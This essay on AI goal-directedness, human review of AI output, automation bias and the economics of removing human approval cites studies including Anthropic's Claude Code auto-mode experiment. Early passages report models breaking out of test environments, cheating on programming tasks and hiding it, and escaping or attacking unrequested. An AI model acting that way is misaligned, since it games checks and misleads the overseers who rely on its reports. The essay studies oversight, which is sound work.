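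The reasoning starts from hard tasks such as developing a new drug, which takes years and runs into surprises that no plan written in advance can cover. Training on such tasks favours systems that notice an obstacle, find a way round it and return to the target. This habit is part of the trained model, so it remains even if the model loses its tools or is limited to a text window. The model may also have learned a different target from the one its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how hard a task must be before this happens. In If Anyone Builds It's *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they are unsure whether curing cancer would require such a driven system, but expect that curing ageing would.

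Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which by their account broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Neither company had asked for this behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training that rewards cheating that goes undetected.

People on the other side argue that a system can be skilled at reaching goals without having a goal of its own. It may be excellent at answering "which action would produce the most X?" and apply the same skill to Y when the question changes, so the user controls the target by choosing the question. If something unexpected happens, the user can describe the new situation and ask again, so the system doesn't need lasting aims to deal with surprises. Developers could train such a system by having people rate whether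 each hour's work looks sensible, without rewarding the result of a six-month project.

The usual reply is that this arrangement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the world changes too fast for a complete plan, people must consult the system continually and carry out steps whose purpose they may not understand, as part of a process they do not direct. Rating each step might also produce a weaker system than rewarding success, and nobody has established how much weaker.

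Some researchers have tried to measure goals and competence separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only imprecisely. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it gained half the extra height its skill allowed. To estimate the 17 cm figure, they test each skill alone and simulate how well the model would do if it used that skill fully in the larger task.

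Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a job. Encouraging instructions helped only somewhat. So a model can have a skill and fail to apply it to the goal it has been given, which supports treating the skill and its use as separate. But the models dated from early 2025 or before, the tasks used at most five blocks, and the study left out reasoning models because they tended to invent the results of their own actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the newest models tested, came closest to 1, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

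*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a later test, also had mixed results. The agent kept to its goal through changes to the environment that did not make the task harder, but irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behaviour. Both studies concern goals that researchers assigned, so neither tests whether hard training gives a system lasting goals of its own, which is what the two sides disagree about. The escapes and unrequested attacks that Bengio describes are more troubling evidence, but the systems involved were already agents, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a model that has only learned to predict. On present evidence, a system's training is a better guide to whether it will pursue goals than whether its output is text.

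### What is left of the distinction

It still matters who carries out the action. If only the clerk can enter payments, a software error cannot empty the account overnight. But a description of who acts has to cover the whole setup, including any script that someone has attached to the system's output and anything the system does while preparing its advice.

It also matters whether the person could refuse the advice without serious consequences. A driver who ignores the recommended route may lose a few minutes. A bank employee who overrules a credit score may have to justify the loan to a manager and answer for it if the customer defaults. A European court has held that such a score can itself be a decision when lenders rely on it heavily. If the consequences of refusing are serious enough, the person who carries out the advice is not really deciding. Those consequences depend on the workplace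 as much as on the software.

Finally, the company needs to establish whether developers trained the system on the results of its advice. The clerk cannot see this on her screen. Two systems could propose the same €3,500 today, although one learned from delivery records and the other from how often clerks clicked "accept". Only the second system's training gave it an incentive to learn what makes her click. The company would need to know how the developer trained its system to tell which kind it has.

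## When human review works and when it fails

A company can keep a clerk in the loop and still have only nominal oversight, meaning review that exists on paper but rarely changes what the system does. Effective oversight requires a reviewer who can understand and judge what the system does, and change it in time. Some scholars have tried to define what such a reviewer needs. Experimenters test reviewers more directly by planting errors and measuring the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong outputs that a reviewer stops.

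### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. By their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her none.
2. Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
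3. Self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which rules out a reviewer who cannot keep her mind on the task.
4. Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility. In their shorthand, effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on how much she has to find out. Suppose the clerk now gets ten seconds for each payment, or 360 payments an hour. She keeps her causal power, because she still has time to press "refuse", but her epistemic access is much worse. To discover that the supplier charged for two boxes too many, she would have to open the invoice and the delivery note and compare them, which would take too long. If the screen showed "charged 12, delivered 10" beside the amount, ten seconds would be plenty.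 Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when an overseer sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex.

A full day at this pace also strains her self-control, since few people can concentrate on 2,880 nearly identical screens. Her intentions may change too if her manager judges her by payments per hour, because she then has a reason to approve a payment she doubts. Sterz and colleagues add that having to file a report after every override can discourage a reviewer who suspects an error but could not easily explain why.

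The four conditions help to diagnose a failed review, but they don't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave this open because it varies with the setting, so a company has to test its clerk to find out whether she is good enough.

### One dangerous command in each session

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports an experiment it ran to compare this check with human reviewers.

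The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

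The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
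| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had behaved the same way, a company using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than it would have stopped without the human reviewers.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

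These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, gains when customers let it run for longer, and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a programmer who could lose a month's work might read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The catch rate also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment.

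The company's data from ordinary use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users can understand a whole plan and have opinions about it, while a single command may mean little out of context. Rejecting a plan can also be a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes.

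Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

None of these limits seems large enough to close a gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the experiment tested only one kind of review, where people approve a long run of short technical prompts. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

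### Automation bias

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Automation bias may also contribute. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is most likely with a system that works well, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may slide into what psychologists call "learned carelessness", and can therefore end up reviewing a good system less carefully than a bad one.

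A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strongly wrong AI advice can sway human reviewers. Sánchez (2026) describes it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partly. The experimenters had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible, but not how often they go wrong in a clinic.

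A system can also mislead reviewers when it fails to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% with them. The clerk in the invoice case may likewise stop reading unmarked invoices once she is used to seeing a mark on every bad one.

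Showing the reviewer evidence seems an obvious protection, and Karnofsky wanted tools to display their reasoning for that purpose. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a version of this with 46 physicians and a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each physician answered a question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

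The sources mattered most when the physician was right and the system was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so a doctor who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support for the system's answer. Still, the result suggests evidence on the screen helps a reviewer catch errors only if she can tell whether it bears on the answer.

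Other studies find much less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, put automation bias in its purest form at about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the errors more severe, though there were too few cases to be sure. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to harmful effect in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low largely because the model was wrong only 120 times. Among those 120 cases the rate was 10%, which matters more to anyone relying on pathologists to catch the model's errors.

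### Deskilling

To overrule a machine, a reviewer has to know how to do the work herself. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch and to step in when something goes wrong. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her point, the operator's skills and grasp of the situation decline as the system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared when most needed.

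The best medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, Sánchez reports, software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a study of four Polish centres, the detection rate of 19 experienced doctors working without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres adopted it. The study compared only three months before adoption with three months after and had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinical use.

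Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that a person who supervises agents gradually loses the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and includes no new experiment.

Some of those studies found less critical thinking and vigilance in people who had used AI for a long time. One recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Another found that experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Developers have also described approving an agent's output as stultifying.

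Mitchell and colleagues' claim about overseers goes further than this evidence. They draw a conclusion about people who supervise AI, but many of the studies follow people who use it to do a task. The developers' shortcuts show poor oversight at one moment, but they don't show that months of overseeing caused it. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this either, because the fall from 17% to 5% happened within a session and might reverse after a night's sleep. A direct test would take two groups of equally skilled people, have one supervise agents for a year while the other did the work by hand, and then compare what share of the same planted errors each group caught.

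Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise when developers use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewers will look even less closely. This is plausible, since a seller who tests different wordings will similarly find the one clerks accept most often. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk, not something they have observed.

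The main objection to Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Their reply is that a person using a search engine evaluates documents, while a person using an agent has to authorise steps in a long plan that is already running. That difference makes the new task harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

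So far we have compared a good reviewer with a bad one. A company deciding whether to keep the clerk also wants to know whether she and the system together do better than the system alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which with a small correction for sample size is:

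*g* = (average score of person with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results mostly concern recommendation tools.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people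 who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This fits the hotel reviews, where people had little basis for choosing between their own judgement and the AI's.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

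Goh and colleagues warned against treating this as an argument for diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, which is a large part of a doctor's work. The researchers had also refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own prompts.

Models and methods have changed since then, and later trials show larger gains for doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians a customised GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82% when they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's main results but 90% in its abstract. Neither group of clinicians using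 the AI differed significantly from the AI alone, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. The transcripts suggest that the AI's assessment was influenced by the clinician's answer when it saw that first, despite an instruction to form an independent view.

The gap between AI alone and clinicians using AI is wider with a newer model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians working on difficult kidney cases had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time alone and 57.5% with AI help. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. AI help rarely led clinicians to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so most of the gap must have come from good suggestions they did not adopt.

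Reviewers can fail by trusting a system too little as well as too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not, on average, improve their reading of chest X-rays, because they gave the AI's output too little weight.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same team's 2024 review for generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the results from 420 papers. The pattern is almost the same as in 2024. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53), but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). That second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The agreement with the 2024 review is still notable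 because the AI systems are newer and almost all the studies are different.

Most of these experiments use test cases, and better scores on them do not necessarily help patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the other patients. The difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, and almost no experiment could ethically include one.

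Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safeguard. Suppose the pay-and-report system gets 20 of 1,000 payments wrong. The company puts the clerk back in the loop, and she stops 10 of the bad payments but also holds up 20 good ones. There are now 30 mistakes instead of 20, so accuracy has fallen. But if each bad payment costs €700 and each delay costs €20, she has cut the loss from €14,000 to €7,400, before counting her wages. Review can be worthwhile even when the person is less accurate than the machine, if the errors she stops cost much more than the ones she adds and she catches enough of them, though a catch rate of 5% would rarely be enough.

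### What happened in chess

For years, chess was the favourite example of people and computers doing better together. Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion, and the next year played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he described a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov concluded that an ordinary player with a good method of using computers could beat both a strong program alone and a stronger player with a worse method.

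The amateurs were good at managing the programs. They knew which kinds of position each one misjudged, compared the programs' suggestions, and told them where to search further. This skill was valuable only while the programs had weaknesses that a person could recognise. As the programs improved, those weaknesses became rarer and harder to see, and a player who overruled the computer was increasingly likely to replace a good move with a worse one. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A careful human may still help by choosing an opening or deciding how long to let the computer search, but this seldom changes the result.

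Chess shows, over time, the same split that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. Human help was useful while the person knew something the machine did not, and it stopped being useful even though people had not become worse at chess.

Chess may be a misleading guide to other work. The whole position is on the board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result that a program can learn from. The clerk, by contrast, can telephone the warehouse and ask how many boxes came off the lorry, a fact the payment system lacks. Her advantage depends less on judgement than on access to facts, so a better system would not remove it unless that system also had the warehouse's data.

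### Conditions in which review helps

The reviewer needs either greater skill than the system or information it lacks, and an easy way to check its output. Breast screening allows easy checking because a radiologist can look at the region the software marks and judge it directly. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of scans with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. Checking is harder for a doctor who receives a fluent diagnosis of a complicated case, because she has to redo much of the reasoning.

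Sánchez offers this difference as an untested explanation of why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. It isn't a rule, because later trials found gains in open-ended work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard double reading, but the trial had no group of scans that only AI read, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

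Dividing the work also seems to help. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they call this finding exploratory and warn that the studies that divided the work may differ from the others in other ways. At the small company, the software would match every document and the clerk would resolve the mismatches. She would see perhaps ten cases a day instead of 2,880, each with a specific question she could answer by calling the warehouse. This would come much closer to meeting the four conditions than asking her to approve every payment, but she would never see an error in an invoice that the software passed.

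### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't catch errors may still be useful to the organisation as somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

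One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They had the power to intervene, but they didn't know the valve was still open, and they made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but it also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room.

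People in such a position seem to sense their lack of control. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Others may judge them more harshly. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

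Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the clerk with ten seconds per payment is not morally responsible for missing the two boxes, because she could not have learned about them in time. Her employer might discipline her anyway, since she approved the payment, and the software's seller could say that a person had checked it. The employer and the seller would then have a reason to keep her in the loop even if she never stopped a bad invoice.

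## Why developers and users remove human approval

A company may keep a human approver so that there is somebody to blame, but it also has reasons to remove that person, and some of them grow stronger as the software improves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that these reasons will usually prevail. Half of the essay is an economic argument that having people approve each step makes a system slower, more expensive and eventually less accurate. In the other half, Gwern argues that systems free to act also learn and reason better, so an advisory-only product would be less intelligent as well as slower.

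### The person as the slowest step

The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a whole job gains when they speed up part of it. If a person takes a share *h* of the time, and the rest of the job becomes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a batch of payments takes an hour, with the software and the clerk each taking half. If the software becomes ten times faster, its half drops from 30 minutes to 3, and the batch takes 33 minutes, about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if the software were infinitely fast, the clerk's 30 minutes would remain, so the batch could be at most twice as fast.

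With the old software, removing the clerk would have made processing the batch twice as fast. With the new software, removing her cuts the time from 33 minutes to 3, which makes processing eleven times as fast. She works as quickly as before, but as the software gets faster, waiting for her takes up a larger share of the total time. Gwern adds that a firm may then accept a replacement that is worse than her in many ways, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

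Gwern uses high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, to show how human approval limits speed. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, faster software could at most double the firm's trading speed, leaving it at a severe disadvantage against firms that don't require human approval.

On 1 August 2012, a fault in software working at this speed cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the software that sent its orders to the market. Some orders triggered an old, defective function, and the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 for customers. Courthouse News, quoting the SEC's order, puts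 Knight's unwanted holdings at about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, plus bets of about $3.15 billion that 74 others would fall. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

Nobody could have approved 1,500 orders a second, so the case supports Gwern's point that speed leads to people being removed from the loop. But Knight could have protected itself in other ways. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders entered. Such a control could have caught the fault without slowing an ordinary day's trading.

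Most work that companies give to AI agents is far less urgent than high-frequency trading. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews about 20 cases and on survey responses from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in use or on trial. Among those who answered the survey's question about delay, 66% could tolerate waiting minutes or longer for a response. Fifteen of the 20 cases could run in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or nightly batches. Paying an invoice half a minute sooner makes no difference if it is due in 30 days. For most firms, the hours that people spend on review matter more than the delay to any one task.

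### More work than people can review

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with many agents. Extra agents speed up the routine parts of a project, but not the parts that need a person to think about something new. The paper also mentions a more hopeful counterpart, Gustafson's law, which assumes that people use extra computing power to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A company could have its agents handle ten times as many routine jobs, but only if a clerk doesn't have to approve each extra job. This gives the company another reason to stop requiring approval.

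*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models what happens if the company takes on the work anyway:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V*/(*κG*)

Here *G* is the number of outputs, *m* is the share of checking that software can do, *V* is the reviewers' capacity, and *κ* is the human effort that each output needs. The formula applies when reviewers cannot keep up. If software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the company checks 60% of its output. If output then doubles and the company hires no more reviewers, the share falls to 40%.

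*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is added. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

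The company's target counted merged changes, so reviewers who approved changes without comment did more to meet it than those who read slowly. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company had unlimited access to AI tools and was keen to use them, so other firms may have moved more slowly.

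It is not clear that AI reviewers help developers keep up with code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. But 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, while 14% disagreed. A person can stop reviewing code line by line and still decide whether a change is a good idea.

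### Wages, demand and safety

When Pan and colleagues also asked why firms build agents, 80% named increased productivity and 72% named fewer hours of human work, but only 12% named reducing risk. If a clerk has to approve every payment, the company loses some of the hours it bought the system to save.

Gwern makes the broader claim that people want to arrive, and that directions are only a substitute for arriving. If Anyone Builds It similarly attributes the push towards agents to eager users and excited investors, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Altman's prediction is better evidence of what sellers hoped for than of what buyers wanted. Among the practitioners whom Pan and colleagues asked about alternatives, 83% preferred agents to ordinary software or human work, but all of them had already deployed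 an agent. Most of the agents in the survey also stopped for a person after a few steps, so customers who want software to do the work may still want to approve the result.

Gwern also argues that removing the person can make a system safer. He points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and that human partners in computer-assisted chess eventually lost games through mistakes as trivial as a misclick. The aviation figure is weak evidence because it leaves out the flights that pilots saved. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence because the automated check and the human testers faced the same dangers, and the check caught far more. The experiment supports replacing a tired reviewer with a good automated check, but not removing the reviewer without a replacement. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) add in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that an AI checking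 another AI may have the same blind spots and so give false confidence.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

In his essay, Gwern gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose to only answer questions, and it can do better where acting helps.

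Gwern then gives reasons to expect a real advantage. One is active learning, in which a system chooses its own examples. Suppose a program has to find the invoice amount above which a manager requires a second signature. If it learns from randomly chosen past invoices, it may need on the order of 1,000 to locate the limit to within a thousandth of the range. If it can choose which amounts to ask about, it can halve the range with each question and needs about ten questions. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a Go program that reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

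Recent training methods support his point. The Chinese company Meituan trained its reasoning model LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with up to 32,000 environments running at once. An earlier stage exposed the model to synthetic examples of agents at work, because a raw model knew too little about such tasks to explore them efficiently. The model therefore learned from prediction first, and practice built on that. A developer who refused to let a model practise would probably get a less capable one, at least for tasks with many steps.

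Few of the actions in Gwern's list require anyone to remove human approval. Many take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, which examples to study or how long to calculate. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, and developers can build practice environments that contain no real bank accounts. A company can also buy a model that learned by acting and use it only for recommendations. In 14 of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases, the firm used an off-the-shelf model without further training, so letting the model act unsupervised would not have taught it anything more.

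Developers can improve a system by training it on real use. Gwern describes how YouTube began training its recommendations on their later effects, instead of only predicting the next video, and reports that one of the researchers called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Bengio and colleagues want to forbid training on the consequences of advice, but YouTube gained from it while viewers still chose what to watch. The LongCat report also acknowledges that skills learned in artificial environments transfer imperfectly to the real world, so developers have some reason to want records of real work. They can collect those records with a person approving each step, though more slowly.

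Gwern's learning argument is therefore a strong reason to let AI practise acting, but a weak reason to let a finished system act without asking a person first. The main argument for removing approval is its cost.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an output would cause harm, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from one harmful output, and *k* the cost of one review, including any delay and false alarms. A review pays if:

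*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, a bad payment costs the company $5,000, and the clerk catches half of them. Reviewing a payment is then worth $2.50 on average. If each review takes her 30 seconds and she costs $60 an hour, it costs $0.50, so the company should keep her. These figures are illustrative, and the table varies them.

| Situation | *p* | *c* | Loss the firm bears | Worth of a review to the firm | Cost |
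|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/1,000 | 50% | $5,000 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Software becomes more reliable | 1/5,000 | 50% | $5,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Others bear four-fifths of the loss | 1/1,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Both | 1/5,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

More reliable software and a smaller share of the loss both bring the firm to break-even, but they affect other people differently. When the software improves, the review prevents less harm, and dropping it may be sensible. If other people bear most of the loss, however, the review still prevents $2.50 of harm, of which only $0.50 would have fallen on the firm. If the clerk's wages rose slightly, the firm would save money by removing her, but suppliers or customers would lose more than the firm saved. Their loss is external harm, meaning damage that falls on people other than the firm or user who chose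 the system.

Catalini and colleagues model this problem across the whole economy. In their model, computing power keeps cutting the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking it can fall. It is then rational for firms to deploy systems that nobody has verified, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. The main remedy they propose is to expand people's capacity to check as fast as agents' capacity to act, for example through better monitoring tools and simulated practice. This remedy includes liability rules that make firms pay for the damage. They test none of this on data, and the cost of checking is less fixed than their model implies. A designer can lower it by putting "charged 12, delivered 10" beside the amount. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking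 when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so checking very accurate output can cost more than checking poor output. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the $2.50 review in the first row would be worth $0.68.

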